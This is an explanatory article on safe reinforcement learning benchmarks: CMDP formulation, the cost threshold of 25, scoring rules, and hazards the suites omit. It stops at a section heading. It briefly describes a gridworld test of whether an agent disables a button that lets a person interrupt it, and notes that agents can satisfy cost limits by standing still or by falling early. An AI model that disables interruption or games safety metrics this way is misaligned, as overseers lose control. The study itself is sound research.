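# Coverage gaps in safe reinforcement learning benchmark suites and what they leave untested

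## How safe reinforcement learning suites test and score a method

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, or agent, observes the state of its surroundings, picks an action and receives a number, the reward, which measures how well it is doing its task. Then the surroundings change and the cycle starts again. Each cycle is called a step. An episode is a run of steps from a fresh start to a stopping point, and the return is the sum of its rewards. The agent's policy is the rule by which it picks actions (now usually a neural network), and training adjusts the policy to raise the average return.

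In safe reinforcement learning, an agent receives a cost for unsafe behaviour as well as a reward for doing its task. For example, a wheeled robot might earn reward for driving to a target and incur a cost of 1 for every step it spends inside a marked danger area. The aim is to earn as much reward as possible while keeping the cost below a stated limit. Researchers compare methods on suites, which are published sets of simulated tasks with a common interface and scoring rules. Because the tasks are simulated, an agent can crash many times without hurting anyone.

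The obvious alternative is to subtract the cost from the reward and train as usual. Ray, Achiam and Amodei gave two reasons against this in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which introduced OpenAI's Safety Gym suite. First, a designer cannot tell before training which penalty will produce the level of safety she wants. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. Second, even a fixed penalty that eventually yields a safe policy doesn't address safety during training. They also acknowledged that somebody still has to write the cost function, and that a mistake in it can produce an unsafe agent just as a mistake in the reward can. They replied that agents can learn cost functions from human data too, and that a rule against hitting people carries over between jobs better than a reward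 for a particular job does. That seems right, but in any particular suite the cost function is already fixed, so an agent that keeps within its limit is safe only with respect to what that function counts.

### The constrained problem and the threshold of 25

The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which the mathematician Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, list its parts: a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $P(s' \mid s,a)$ that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function $r(s,a)$, and one or more cost functions $c_i(s,a)$, each with its own limit $d_i$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. With a single cost, which is how Safety Gym scores agents, the problem is

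$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\Big]\le d.$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\tau$ is an episode that the policy produces, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many such episodes, and $d$ is the cost threshold. When a paper calls a method safe on a task, it usually means that $J_c(\pi)\le d$ held for the trained policy. (Stricter constraints exist, such as a limit at every single step.)

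Suppose an episode lasts 1,000 steps, each unsafe step has a cost of 1, each safe step has a cost of 0, and the limit is $d=25$. A policy that is unsafe in 2.5% of its steps has an average total cost of 25, so it passes. If each step stood for a tenth of a second, the robot would spend 2.5 seconds of every 100 in violation and still count as safe. The score also ignores how unsafe steps are spread across episodes, so a policy with 25 in every episode gets the same score as one with nine clean episodes followed by one with 250. In CMDP theory, reaching the limit can even be optimal. Altman showed that the best policy may have to choose its actions partly at random, and Kushwaha and colleagues explain that this is because a mixture of actions can meet the limit exactly when a fixed choice would exceed it or fall short.

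Cost limits in different papers may not be comparable, because some apply to discounted cost and others to undiscounted cost. Many papers define the CMDP with a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1, which multiplies the cost at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, whereas Safety Gym scores methods on undiscounted totals. With $\gamma=0.99$, a policy that is unsafe in a steady 2.5% of steps has a discounted cost of about 2.5 and an undiscounted cost of 25. A limit of 25 is therefore about ten times looser when it applies to discounted cost. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) defines the problem with discounting but reports undiscounted totals, so it is worth checking which quantity a threshold applies to.

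The cost limit of 25 comes from Safety Gym's experiments. Ray and colleagues deliberately left the threshold out of the environments because they considered it a choice for the system's human designer. For their own runs they set $d=25$ and listed it among the hyperparameters, next to the network sizes and batch sizes. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used the same limit in *Safety-Gymnasium*, the successor suite, and Tomilin and colleagues still call a policy safe when its episodic cost stays below 25. The limit is a convention for comparing algorithms, not an estimate of tolerable harm.

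The same method can look safe or unsafe depending on the threshold and how long it trains. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) compares methods on three simulated running tasks with a speed limit, using much tighter thresholds of 0.2, 1 and 5, one for each task. After a million training steps, MACPO, an established method, met all three thresholds but earned very low reward, because its robots were still moving slowly. After ten million steps, it met only the loosest threshold.

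### The methods that recur in the results

Most of the methods start from PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used RL algorithm that improves the policy in small updates, or from its older relative TRPO. Plain PPO ignores cost, so experimenters run it as an unconstrained baseline to check that pursuing reward alone is unsafe on a task. If PPO stays below the cost threshold without a safety mechanism, a safe method's low cost on that task is only weak evidence that its own mechanism works.

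Constrained methods differ mainly in how they bring the cost into the update:

- Lagrangian methods (PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian) train the agent on the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost. The multiplier $\lambda$ rises while the average cost is above $d$ and falls while it is below.
- The PID-controlled penalty borrows a device from industrial control. It sets $\lambda$ from the current excess cost, the accumulated excess and the rate of change, which damps the swings that a plain Lagrangian method tends to produce.
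- CPO (constrained policy optimisation) looks only at policies close to the current one, the "trust region", and solves approximately for the best of these that meets the limit. PCPO takes a step towards higher reward first and then projects the result back onto the policies that meet the limit.
- FOCOPS and CUP also work in two stages. FOCOPS solves the constrained update over all nearby policies and then fits the neural network to the solution; CUP follows a similar plan, and both avoid CPO's expensive second-order calculations.
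- A fixed penalty subtracts the cost from the reward at a constant weight. P3O makes the weight grow while the agent is breaking the limit.
- CRPO has no penalty weight. It takes a step that improves reward when the estimated cost is within the threshold, and a step that reduces cost when it isn't.
- Sauté adds the remaining safety budget to what the agent observes, so that the policy can behave differently with 20 units left than with none.

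The Lagrangian update is simple enough to write out, and it explains a good deal of what appears in the results. After each batch of episodes,

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda+\alpha\,(J_c(\pi)-d)\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is a small step size. With $\alpha=0.01$ and $d=25$, a batch that averages a cost of 40 raises $\lambda$ by 0.15, and a batch that averages 10 lowers it by the same amount. Kushwaha and colleagues describe $\lambda$ as the price of a violation. The price moves only after the agent has overspent, and then the policy needs time to respond, so the cost can swing above and below the limit for much of training.

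Ji and colleagues saw this in their own runs, where PPO-Lagrangian spent more of its training both far above and far below the limit than CPO did. The PID version earned similar reward and entered the range they labelled strongly unsafe less often. But CPO's updates rely on approximations that can be wrong, and Ray and colleagues blamed these for its failure to meet the limit on virtually all of Safety Gym's tasks.

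### How Safety Gym scores an agent

Safety Gym has 18 tasks with constraints, and Ray and colleagues proposed a protocol for scoring agents on them that later work has largely kept. It records three quantities. The first two are the average return $J_r$ and the average episodic cost $J_c$, which at the end of training describe the finished policy. The third is the cost rate,

$$\rho_c=\frac{\text{total cost over all of training}}{\text{total number of training steps}},$$

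which describes how much unsafe behaviour it took to get there. With 1,000-step episodes and $d=25$, the average training episode respects the limit when $\rho_c\le 25/1000=0.025$.

Ray and colleagues called the choice of a cost rate "potentially controversial" but defended it because it allows comparison between runs of different lengths. They conceded that a dangerous start has little effect on the rate if the run is very long, and that a run whose cost swings wildly can have the same rate as a steady one. A low rate can also still allow many unsafe steps, which matters to anyone who plans to train on real hardware. Their simpler robots trained for ten million steps, so at a cost rate of 0.025, a training run that counts as compliant includes 250,000 unsafe steps. The four-legged robot, Doggo, trained for a hundred million steps, which at the same rate means 2.5 million unsafe steps.

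Ray and colleagues rank every agent that breaks the limit below every agent that keeps it, regardless of return. Between two agents that keep the limit and have had the same amount of training, one dominates if it is better on return or cost rate and at least as good on the other measure. If one has the higher return and the other has the lower cost rate, neither dominates.

Under this rule, no amount of reward can make up for a violation, but some useless agents rank near the top. On the six Doggo tasks, PPO-Lagrangian finished with a return of 0.0 on a scale where unconstrained PPO scores 1, while CPO reached 0.552. PPO-Lagrangian's average violation was 0.021, close enough to zero to count as compliant, while CPO's was 1.065, slightly worse than unconstrained PPO's. PPO-Lagrangian therefore ranks higher, even though its robot learned essentially nothing useful. A low cost needs to be read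 alongside the return, because an agent can often avoid hazards by standing still.

Those figures are normalised, because raw returns on different tasks aren't comparable. For each task, Ray and colleagues divided the agent's return by PPO's return and its cost rate by PPO's cost rate. For the violation they used

$$\bar M_c=\frac{\max(0,\;J_c-d)}{\max(\varepsilon,\;J_c^{\text{PPO}}-d)},$$

with a tiny $\varepsilon$ to prevent division by zero, and then averaged over tasks and over three random seeds (repetitions of training from different random starting points). The $\max(0,\cdot)$ in the numerator is a sensible precaution, since it prevents very low cost on one task from cancelling an excess on another. The denominator is more debatable. Take a method that averages a cost of 35, ten above the limit. On a task where PPO averages 45, its violation is 10/20, or 0.5. On a task where PPO averages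 225, the same excess comes to 10/200, or 0.05. Identical overshoots thus count for less on the tasks where an unconstrained agent is most dangerous.

Later papers have kept the threshold test but summarise the results differently. Ji and colleagues divide the cost by the limit, so a value above 1.00 is a violation, and report each task separately. Tomilin and colleagues count the tasks on which a method is safe and its "wins", the tasks on which it earned the highest reward of all the safe methods. They train each method with ten seeds and test the final policy over 128 episodes. Costs of 26 and 260 are the same failure in a count of safe tasks, but the larger cost adds more to an average of normalised violations, so the two summaries can rank the same methods differently.

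### The suites

The oldest suite in common use is AI Safety Gridworlds, which Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2017. Its agents move on small grids, and by Ray and colleagues' account only one of the grids measures safe exploration. Safety Gym followed with simulated robots, and Safety-Gymnasium replaced it after its underlying software was no longer maintained. *GUARD* (Generalized Unified SAfe Reinforcement Learning Development Benchmark) is meant to bring the field's divergent experimental set-ups onto one extensible platform. In *SafeOR-Gym*, Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues (2025) moved from robots to industrial planning, arguing that robotics suites leave out the mix of yes-or-no and how-much decisions that real operations require. CRAX is mainly designed for speed. It runs both simulation and training on a graphics processor, and Tomilin and colleagues measured peak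 throughput 25 to 180 times that of Safety-Gymnasium.

More suites have appeared since June 2026. *OopsieVerse* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026), which appeared at the end of that month, has 32 household tasks in which the safety signal is physical damage to objects or to the robot. *PowerZooJax* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has five tasks based on running an electricity grid, some with two or three separate costs. In *OmniPiano* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), robotic hands play the piano, and 480 of the 912 task settings are in a safe-RL track. Benchmarks aimed at robot manipulation in particular also appeared in these months, including *SafeStage* (2026), *MANIGUARD* (2026) and *HARP-Bench* (2026), which covers robots that work around active humans.

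| Suite | Year | Simulator | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Gridworlds | 2017 | None (two-dimensional grids) | Small discrete worlds that each illustrate a kind of safety failure |
| Safety Gym | 2019 | MuJoCo | Three robots that navigate, press buttons or push boxes among hazards |
| Safe-Control-Gym | 2022 | PyBullet | Classic control problems with constraints and disturbances |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym | 2022 | PyBullet | Short movement tasks for a ball, car, drone and ant |
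| Safety-Gymnasium | 2023 | MuJoCo, Isaac Gym | Navigation, speed-limited running and robotic hands, for one or several agents |
| GUARD | 2024 | MuJoCo | Extensible platform for many robots, tasks and constraints |
| HASARD | 2025 | ViZDoom | First-person tasks in a 3D game world, from camera images |
| SafeOR-Gym | 2025 | Own code, no physics engine | Nine planning, scheduling and control problems from industry |
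| CRAX | 2026 | MJX (MuJoCo for graphics processors) | Eight navigation, locomotion and reaching tasks at three difficulty levels |
| OopsieVerse | 2026 | OmniGibson, RoboCasa | Household manipulation with mechanical, thermal and fluid damage |
| PowerZooJax | 2026 | Own power-grid model | Five tasks in electricity markets, networks and a data centre |
| OmniPiano | 2026 | MuJoCo | Piano playing under limits on joints, power and contact force |

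MuJoCo, PyBullet and Isaac Gym are physics engines, which compute how simulated bodies move and collide. ViZDoom is a research version of the video game *Doom*.

The suites on this list are less varied than their number suggests, because some are based on others. Safety-Gymnasium reused Safety Gym's three robots and three main tasks, and CRAX modelled its navigation and speed-limit tasks on Safety-Gymnasium. Doing well on all three is therefore weaker evidence for a method than doing well on three independent suites would be.

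The newer suites have not displaced the older ones, which papers from October and November 2026 still use. *CORMA* (2026), which presents a method for learning from recorded data under several constraints at once, tests it on Safety-Gymnasium and Bullet-Safety-Gym. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) uses datasets from the same two suites and from MetaDrive, a driving simulator. For now, a claim that a new method is safe quite likely rests on tasks designed several years ago.

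### What counts as a coverage gap

A coverage gap is a hazard, constraint structure, task family or test condition that a safety claim depends on and that the suite does not test. The same suite can therefore have a serious gap for one claim and none for another. For example, Safety-Gymnasium does not include an electricity grid, so it cannot support a claim about dispatching generators, but this omission does not affect a claim about wheeled robots.

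A warehouse operator who wants to train a mobile robot on a floor where people walk might read that a method is safe on Safety-Gymnasium. She must then decide whether to trust it with the job.

The absence of people from Safety-Gymnasium's navigation tasks is not a gap if the claim is only that the method keeps its average cost below 25 on those tasks. The operator's claim is much broader, and depends on how the method behaves near people, whether an average is an acceptable form of limit when the unsafe event is a collision with a member of staff, and what the robot does during the millions of steps before it learns a good policy. Ji and colleagues acknowledge part of this, writing that constraints to do with people working alongside AI systems are "paramount" and that their suite does not yet fully include them.

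## Which hazards the suites contain and which they leave out

A warehouse robot could run over somebody's foot, knock stock off a shelf or leave a fire door blocked overnight. A suite tests for one of these hazards only if its tasks contain something similar and add to the cost signal when it happens. The robot's operator therefore needs a list of everything that adds to the cost. That list should come from the task code, because pictures, descriptions and training logs can all be misleading.

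### Listing the sources of cost

Safety Gym's 18 constrained tasks combine three robots, two difficulty levels and three jobs: driving to a target (Goal), pressing the highlighted button (Button) and pushing a box to a target (Push). The robot can hit some objects without penalty. At Level 1, Ray and colleagues placed one such object in each Goal task (a vase, which represents a fragile object) and one in each Push task (a pillar). The suite's main source file, *engine.py*, also offers walls, which a comment describes as barriers with no constraint.

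Safety Gym reports a type of cost only when it occurs, so a list compiled from the logs of one training run omits any type the robot did not incur. To avoid this gap, ALF, a separate RL library that can run these tasks, uses a list of cost names copied from the source code. That list has three entries for vases, covering contact, movement and displacement. But *engine.py* sets the displacement cost to zero by default, so a listed cost may never add anything to the total.

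The documentation can also be ambiguous. According to the description of Safety-Gymnasium's *multi goal* task, the robots have to avoid colliding with each other, but the task's cost table lists only danger zones and vases. Readers would have to check the code to find out whether a collision between robots incurs a cost.

In Safety Gym, danger zones carry a cost in all 18 tasks and are the only source of cost in six. Wrong buttons and moving objects each carry a cost in six tasks, vases in three and pillars in three. A claim that a method protects fragile objects therefore rests on the three tasks with vases, even if the paper reports results on more.

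The problem gets worse when researchers run only part of the suite. For those with little computing power, Ray and colleagues recommend six tasks, called SG6, chosen to include every robot, job and level. In four of the six, zones are the only source of cost, and hitting a pillar adds no cost in any of them.

### Eight questions to ask about each element

Once the list exists, the same questions apply to every item on it:

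- Is it solid? A pillar stops a robot, but a robot can drive through a danger zone with no physical effect at all.
- Does it move, and if so, does it respond to the robot?
- Can the agent detect it before the cost arrives?
- Can the agent undo the harm?
- Does the cost arrive in the same step as the mistake, or later?
- Does the cost grow with the severity of the harm, or is it a matter of yes or no?
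- Does the harm come from something the agent does, or from something it fails to do?
- Who or what gets hurt: a person, an object, the robot itself, or nothing in particular?

*GUARD* has a smaller scheme with three attributes: whether a robot can pass through the element ("trespassability"), whether the element moves, and whether it occupies flat ground or three-dimensional space. The paper's summary table probably has the "trespassable" and "untrespassable" row labels swapped. The text defines a trespassable element as one that a robot can violate with no change in its behaviour, and describes floating 3D hazards as trespassable. The table lists hazards as untrespassable and pillars, which Safety Gym made rigid, as trespassable. Every other entry is also reversed, except ghosts, which can be either.

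### What the robots have to avoid

Safety Gym uses "hazard" for a flat circle on the ground that the robot must not enter. ("Zone" is clearer, since "hazard" can also mean any source of cost.) Vases are light blocks that the robot must not touch or move, and pillars are rigid and fixed in place. In the Button tasks, every button except the highlighted one is wrong, so a button that was correct a moment ago may now incur a cost if pressed. Gremlins move in small circles regardless of what the robot does. All the standard tasks assign a cost of 1 to an unsafe step and 0 to a safe one, whatever the source of the cost. An unsafe step therefore has the same cost whether the robot brushes against a vase or rams it, and whether it hits one object or two.

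Safety-Gymnasium has all of these, and Ji and colleagues added three other kinds of limit. In the Circle tasks, the robot earns reward by following a circle that extends beyond a pair of boundary walls, and it incurs a cost if it crosses a wall from the inside. In the Velocity tasks, it earns reward by running and incurs a cost above a speed limit. In a set of tasks where robotic hands throw and catch a ball, the cost depends on the joint angles of one finger. A joint that can turn between −20° and 20° must stay between −10° and 10°, and a harder version also keeps two joints with a range of 0° to 90° between 22.5° and 67.5°. Each permitted range is the middle half of the joint's full range, and nothing in the simulation breaks when a joint moves outside it.

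The speed limits have a similar origin. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Velocity* page, the limit is half the top speed that the agent reaches once training has converged, so a faster robot gets a higher limit. The cost is 1 above the limit and 0 below it. (Ji and colleagues' paper describes the cost as the speed itself, which is another reason to check the code.) Basing the limit on top speed is a sensible way to make tasks equally demanding for different robots, but the limit is unrelated to the damage a robot does at a given speed.

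GUARD has Safety Gym's five elements and adds floating spheres for drones and robot arms to avoid, as well as "ghosts", which move towards the robot. If $d_{\text{robot}}$ is the vector from the ghost to the robot and $d_{\text{origin}}$ is the vector from the ghost to the centre of the arena, the ghost's velocity is

$$\dot x=\begin{cases}v_0\,d_{\text{origin}} & \text{if } \lVert d_{\text{origin}}\rVert>r_0\\ v_1\,d_{\text{robot}} & \text{if } \lVert d_{\text{origin}}\rVert\le r_0 \text{ and } \lVert d_{\text{robot}}\rVert>r_1\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

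A ghost more than $r_0$ from the centre moves back towards it. Inside that radius, the ghost approaches the robot, slows down as it gets closer, and stops at a distance of $r_1$. The user sets $r_1$ and the speeds, so ghosts can range from ones that keep their distance to ones that catch a robot that stays still.

GUARD isolates the effect of movement by comparing tasks with eight zones to tasks with eight ghosts, using the same rule to compute cost. The raw cost of TRPO, the unconstrained baseline, increased for every robot when ghosts replaced zones. For most constrained methods, cost relative to TRPO fell, and the paper concludes that safe RL methods are resilient to harder constraints. That conclusion doesn't follow, because the ratio can fall while a method's own cost rises. If TRPO's cost rises from 50 to 150 and a method's cost rises from 25 to 60, the ratio falls from 0.5 to 0.4 although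 the method's cost more than doubles. The experiment does show that hazards that approach the robot separate the methods better. The gap in cost between two of the penalty-based methods, TRPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-IPO, was much wider with ghosts.

In CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues use five types of cost, for hazards, speed, height, contact and leaving a boundary. The hazards include solid obstacles, which add a cost when the robot touches them, and zones that the robot can pass through. In a round zone of radius $r$, the cost is proportional to $1-d/r$, where $d$ is the distance from the centre, so it grows as the robot goes deeper. The Pathway task, in which a two-legged robot must avoid stepping in zones, squares this quantity, so a foot that lands a tenth of the way in from the edge incurs a hundredth of the cost at the centre. The height cost also grows gradually once a humanoid robot rises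 above an imaginary low ceiling. The contact cost applies to a six-legged robot that has to walk without putting certain feet on the ground. Speed and boundary costs are binary by default.

Safe-Control-Gym and Bullet-Safety-Gym use much the same hazards, mainly limits on position and speed and obstacles to avoid. The table below lists the elements of the four larger suites. A dash means no object is involved, and "fixed rule" means the limit stays the same throughout training, so the agent can learn it from experience even if no sensor shows it.

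| Element | Solid? | Moves? | Detectable? | Reversible? | Timing | Severity | Caused by | Harm to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zones (Safety Gym) | No | No | Yes | Yes | Immediate | Yes/no | Acting | Nothing specific |
| Vases (Safety Gym) | Yes | If pushed | Yes | No, but displacement is free | Immediate | Yes/no | Acting | Object |
| Pillars (Safety Gym) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Immediate | Yes/no | Acting | Nothing specific |
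| Wrong buttons (Safety Gym) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Immediate | Yes/no | Acting | Nothing specific |
| Gremlins (Safety Gym) | Yes | In a fixed circle | Yes | Yes | Immediate | Yes/no | Acting | Object |
| Boundaries (Safety-Gymnasium, CRAX) | No | No | Fixed rule | Yes | Immediate | Yes/no | Acting | Nothing specific |
| Speed limits (Safety-Gymnasium, CRAX) | – | – | Fixed rule | Yes | Immediate | Yes/no | Acting | Nothing specific |
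| Finger-joint limits (Safety-Gymnasium) | – | – | Fixed rule | Yes | Immediate | Yes/no | Acting or holding still | Robot |
| 3D hazards (GUARD) | No | No | Yes | Yes | Immediate | Charge on entry | Acting | Nothing specific |
| Ghosts (GUARD) | Either | Towards the robot | Yes | Yes | Immediate | Charge on entry or touch | Acting or standing still | Nothing specific |
| Zones and obstacles (CRAX) | Either | No | Yes, in navigation | Yes | Immediate | Graded in round zones | Acting | Nothing specific |
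| Height limit (CRAX) | – | – | Fixed rule | Yes | Immediate | Graded | Acting | Nothing specific |
| Foot contact (CRAX) | – | – | Fixed rule | Yes | Immediate | Per foot | Acting or standing still | Nothing specific |
| Falling, in Pathway only (CRAX) | – | – | Fixed rule | No | Immediate | One-off charge | Acting or failing to balance | Robot |

Ray and colleagues justified their five elements by their different dynamics: a robot can pass through zones, vases give way, pillars don't, gremlins move, and a robot can mistake a wrong button for its goal. This description is fair, and it explains why the second and third columns vary so much. The other columns vary much less. Every cost depends only on the current step, and no element represents a person.

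Safety Gym lets users combine any number of elements, choose which ones carry a cost and load their own robots. Someone building a suite could therefore fill several of the gaps below with little work. This flexibility doesn't help a reader judge a published result, because that result comes only from the tasks the researchers ran.

### Irreversible damage

The vases come closest to something that a robot can permanently damage. Level 2 of Safety-Gymnasium's Goal task has ten of them, and it assigns a cost for touching a vase and for the time the vase is moving, but not for where it ends up. If the robot knocks all ten across the arena, and each knock takes two steps of contact and sliding, the total cost is 20. The usual limit is 25, so the episode counts as safe if the robot also stays out of the zones, even though ten real vases would be broken.

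A fall can also destroy a real robot, but most CRAX tasks with legged robots add no cost for falling. For robots that can lose their balance, the episode ends when the body leaves a "healthy" range of heights or angles, but Pathway is the only task whose cost formula includes a term for falling. The Velocity task's formula includes only speed. Because cost stops accumulating when the episode ends, falling early can keep a robot within the cost limit. If each step over the speed limit adds 1 to the cost, a humanoid that speeds from its first step and falls on its twentieth has an episodic cost of 20. That is within the cost limit of 25, although its reward would be poor.

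Ray and colleagues considered reversibility and rejected it as a general definition of safety. Some researchers call an agent safe if it never enters a state from which it can't return. Ray and colleagues object that this "rules out irreversible good actions as well as bad". A robot that bakes bread or welds two pipes together has done something permanent that its owner wanted. The objection is right, but it applies only to treating every irreversible act as unsafe, so a suite can still include a few things that break permanently. OopsieVerse does roughly this with its physical-damage signal.

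### Side effects and interruption

A side effect is a change to the surroundings that the agent makes on its way to a goal and that its reward doesn't account for. The navigation suites measure what happens to the robot more than they measure its side effects. In CRAX's Push task, for example, contact with a hazard counts only when the robot itself touches it, not when the block it is pushing does. A warehouse robot trained this way might learn to keep out of a freshly painted area but still push a pallet through it.

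AI Safety Gridworlds is the main exception. In its side-effects task, a box stands between the agent and its goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where the agent can never get it out, while a slightly longer route leaves it movable. The agent is rewarded for reaching the goal quickly, but a performance score hidden from the agent also takes the box into account. Jan Leike and colleagues tested two standard agents of the time, A2C and Rainbow, on the whole set of tasks and found that neither could solve it satisfactorily.

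Two other gridworlds cover conditions missing from the matrix. In one, a person may interrupt the agent on its way to the goal, and the agent can press a button that disables the interruption. This tests whether the agent leaves the button alone. In the other, the agent learns to walk around lava and then faces a layout in which the lava has moved slightly. This tests whether the agent still avoids the lava after a change in its surroundings (a "distribution shift").

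A researcher can't directly run a constrained method such as CPO on the side-effects task, because the method needs a cost signal at each step and the score is deliberately hidden from the agent. The task therefore tests whether an agent avoids harm that nobody has specified, which Safety Gym and its successors don't test because they give the agent an explicit cost to respect.

### Delayed harm and rare severe events

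In every row of the matrix the cost arrives immediately, but much real harm is delayed. A motor that runs too hot may fail a week later, and a forklift that clips a shelf support may cause the shelf to collapse when somebody next loads it. Delay makes learning harder because the agent has to work out which of many earlier actions caused the harm. Discounting also reduces the weight of delayed costs. With $\gamma=0.99$, a cost that arrives 500 steps after the mistake has a weight of $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.007, so a cost of 100 influences the agent's decision as much as an immediate cost of 0.7. Harm that arrives after the episode has ended has no influence.

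Immediate cost signals make a benchmark easier to interpret because a failure reflects how a method handles constraints rather than how well it traces causes. But the results can't show whether the method would detect a slow-acting hazard.

The suites also contain almost no rare, severe events, and no element that does nothing in 999 episodes and causes a disaster in the next. In Safety-Gymnasium's Goal task at Level 1, eight zones are present in every episode, so the agent gets constant practice at avoiding them, and each step in a zone incurs the same small cost. The fall in CRAX's Pathway task comes closest to a single event that matters more than its duration.

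Even if there were one, the usual tests could easily miss it. Take a policy that is otherwise spotless but causes an accident with a cost of 1,000 once in every 1,000 episodes. Its average cost is 1, far below 25. In the 128 test episodes that Tomilin and colleagues use, the chance of seeing at least one accident is

$$1-0.999^{128}\approx 0.12.$$

Eighty-eight percent of evaluations would report an average cost of zero. Testing for rare accidents would require making them happen more often than they naturally do, or running far more episodes.

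### Hidden hazards

The navigation robots sense their surroundings very well. In Safety-Gymnasium's Goal task at Level 1, the robot and the objects start in a square with sides of 3 units, and the simulated lidar (a sensor that measures distance and direction) has a range of 3 units, enough to reach from one side of the square to the other. Each type of object has its own lidar channel, so the robot never has to distinguish a vase from a zone. By default, Safety Gym computes the readings from a list of objects instead of tracing rays through the scene, so a pillar can't hide a gremlin.

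Most of the collisions that worry a warehouse operator start when someone steps out from behind a shelf. If a method has been tested only in a world without blind corners, she can't tell whether it slows down before one. Safety Gym's builder could produce a crude version of this hazard with very little work, since *engine.py* has a separate switch for observing each type of object and a setting for lidar based on ray tracing. The camera-only versions of these tasks also add some uncertainty, because the robot can't see what is outside the picture.

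One of CRAX's tasks may unintentionally have hazards that the agent can't observe. Tomilin and colleagues list 17 observed values for the two-legged robot in Pathway. The robot has nine degrees of freedom, and eight positions plus nine velocities already make 17, which would leave no values for the location of the randomly placed zones. But they also write that every agent has lidar, so someone would need to check the code to see whether the robot observes the zones.

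Letting an agent find objects without searching for them can make a task look easier than it is. *SPOC* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) measured this for a different kind of agent, a language model that plans household chores for a simulated one-armed robot. GPT-5 mini finished 36% of its tasks without breaking a safety rule when it could send the robot straight to any object, seen or unseen, and 24% when the robot had to search the room first. The test was small, and the gap amounts to three tasks out of 25.

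### Harm to people

None of the elements in the matrix behaves like a person. The gremlin moves in a circle whether or not a robot is in the way, whereas a person would step aside, freeze or walk towards the robot to see what it was doing. GUARD's ghosts respond to the robot, but only by approaching it. In the tasks with several robots, the other robots are also learning, which makes their movements less predictable, but they are still a poor model of a warehouse worker.

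A yes/no cost is also a problem because it is the same for a nudge and a broken leg. When a robot touches somebody, the harm depends on the robot's speed and weight and on which part of the body it hits. Speed limits would help if they were based on what a person can withstand, but the limits in Safety-Gymnasium and CRAX are based on what the robot can do. CRAX's humanoid has a limit of 1.41 metres per second at Level 1 because that is how fast an unconstrained humanoid runs.

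This gap is striking because the research is usually motivated by preventing harm to people. Ray and colleagues open with robots that must never injure the humans around them, and say their tasks are inspired by practical safety problems in robotics but do not simulate them exactly. Ji and colleagues admit the gap in their own suite and warn that results may not transfer well to complex, safety-critical applications in the real world. The GUARD paper makes a stronger claim, that its eight types of constraint "comprehensively cover the safety requirements encountered in real-world applications". The matrix does not support this. All eight types require the agent to keep away from something, and the same paper lists speed control and safety in tasks with a lot of physical contact as future work.

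The warehouse operator can use a result from any of these suites to judge how well a method avoids static and moving objects. HARP-Bench is closer to her problem because it includes active humans, but it tests manipulation, not driving.

### Harm from inaction

An easy way to check whether a task contains harm from inaction is to run a policy that does nothing and measure its cost. In Safety Gym, that cost should be zero or close to it. The layout generator leaves a clear space around each object, and for gremlins this space contains their whole path, so they can't reach a robot that stays at its starting point.

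Some tasks would fail the check, but for reasons that have little to do with preventing harm. In CRAX's Lift task, a six-legged robot that stands still with a forbidden foot on the floor incurs a cost at every time step. A two-legged robot that does nothing in Pathway falls over. In Safety-Gymnasium's harder finger task, a perfectly straight finger already breaks the limit. In all three, the agent has to correct its own posture, not stop something going wrong in the world around it.

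GUARD has one task, Defense, in which the robot has to protect something. A group of moving targets heads for a protected circle and turns away if the robot comes close enough, so a robot that does nothing lets them in. GUARD counts this in the reward, which rises with the targets' distance from the circle. The cost covers only the zones or ghosts the user has added, so a robot could abandon the circle and still have a perfect safety score. If the protected area were a crowded pavement, most people would want the cost to include failing to protect it.

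SPOC counts failure to act as a safety violation. It covers five household hazards: fire, fluid, injury, damage to objects and pollution. The agent must switch off an appliance within a set number of steps to avoid a fire, and turn off the water in time to avoid a flood. Kim and colleagues call these step constraints, because an action such as opening a tap starts a countdown for the action that has to follow. They also use state constraints, which require something to be true before the agent acts, such as a bowl being clean before food goes into it. The agent fails the whole task if it violates any constraint.

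In SPOC, the agent has usually caused the danger itself by turning something on, so the benchmark tests whether it clears up after itself more than whether it would deal with a fire that somebody else started. Even the best model tested, OpenAI's o4-mini, succeeded in only 28% of tasks when the instructions spelled out the safety rules and 1.33% when it had to infer them. The models date from 2025 and much stronger ones now exist, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

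SPOC tests planners, though, not constrained control. A language model picks from 13 ready-made actions such as "open" and "turn off", and nobody trains it against a cost limit. SPOC has only five tasks for each hazard and no training set, so a researcher couldn't use it to compare CPO with PPO-Lagrangian. But the same hazard would fit fairly easily into a constrained Markov decision process. The designer could assign a cost of 1 to every step in which a tap has been running for more than, say, 50 steps, and include the running time in what the agent observes. Without the running time, two situations that look identical to the agent could have different costs, and the agent couldn't tell that the sink was about to overflow.

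## Which constraint structures the suites use and what they leave unchecked

A list of hazards shows what adds to the cost, but a safety rule must also specify how to count the cost and how much to allow. The mathematical form of such a rule is its constraint structure. For example, one rule may let a robot touch the shelving in 25 steps per shift on average, while another forbids any contact. Both can use the same contact sensor, yet a policy that satisfies the first rule may break the second every day. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven common constraint structures.

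### Seven ways to write a safety limit

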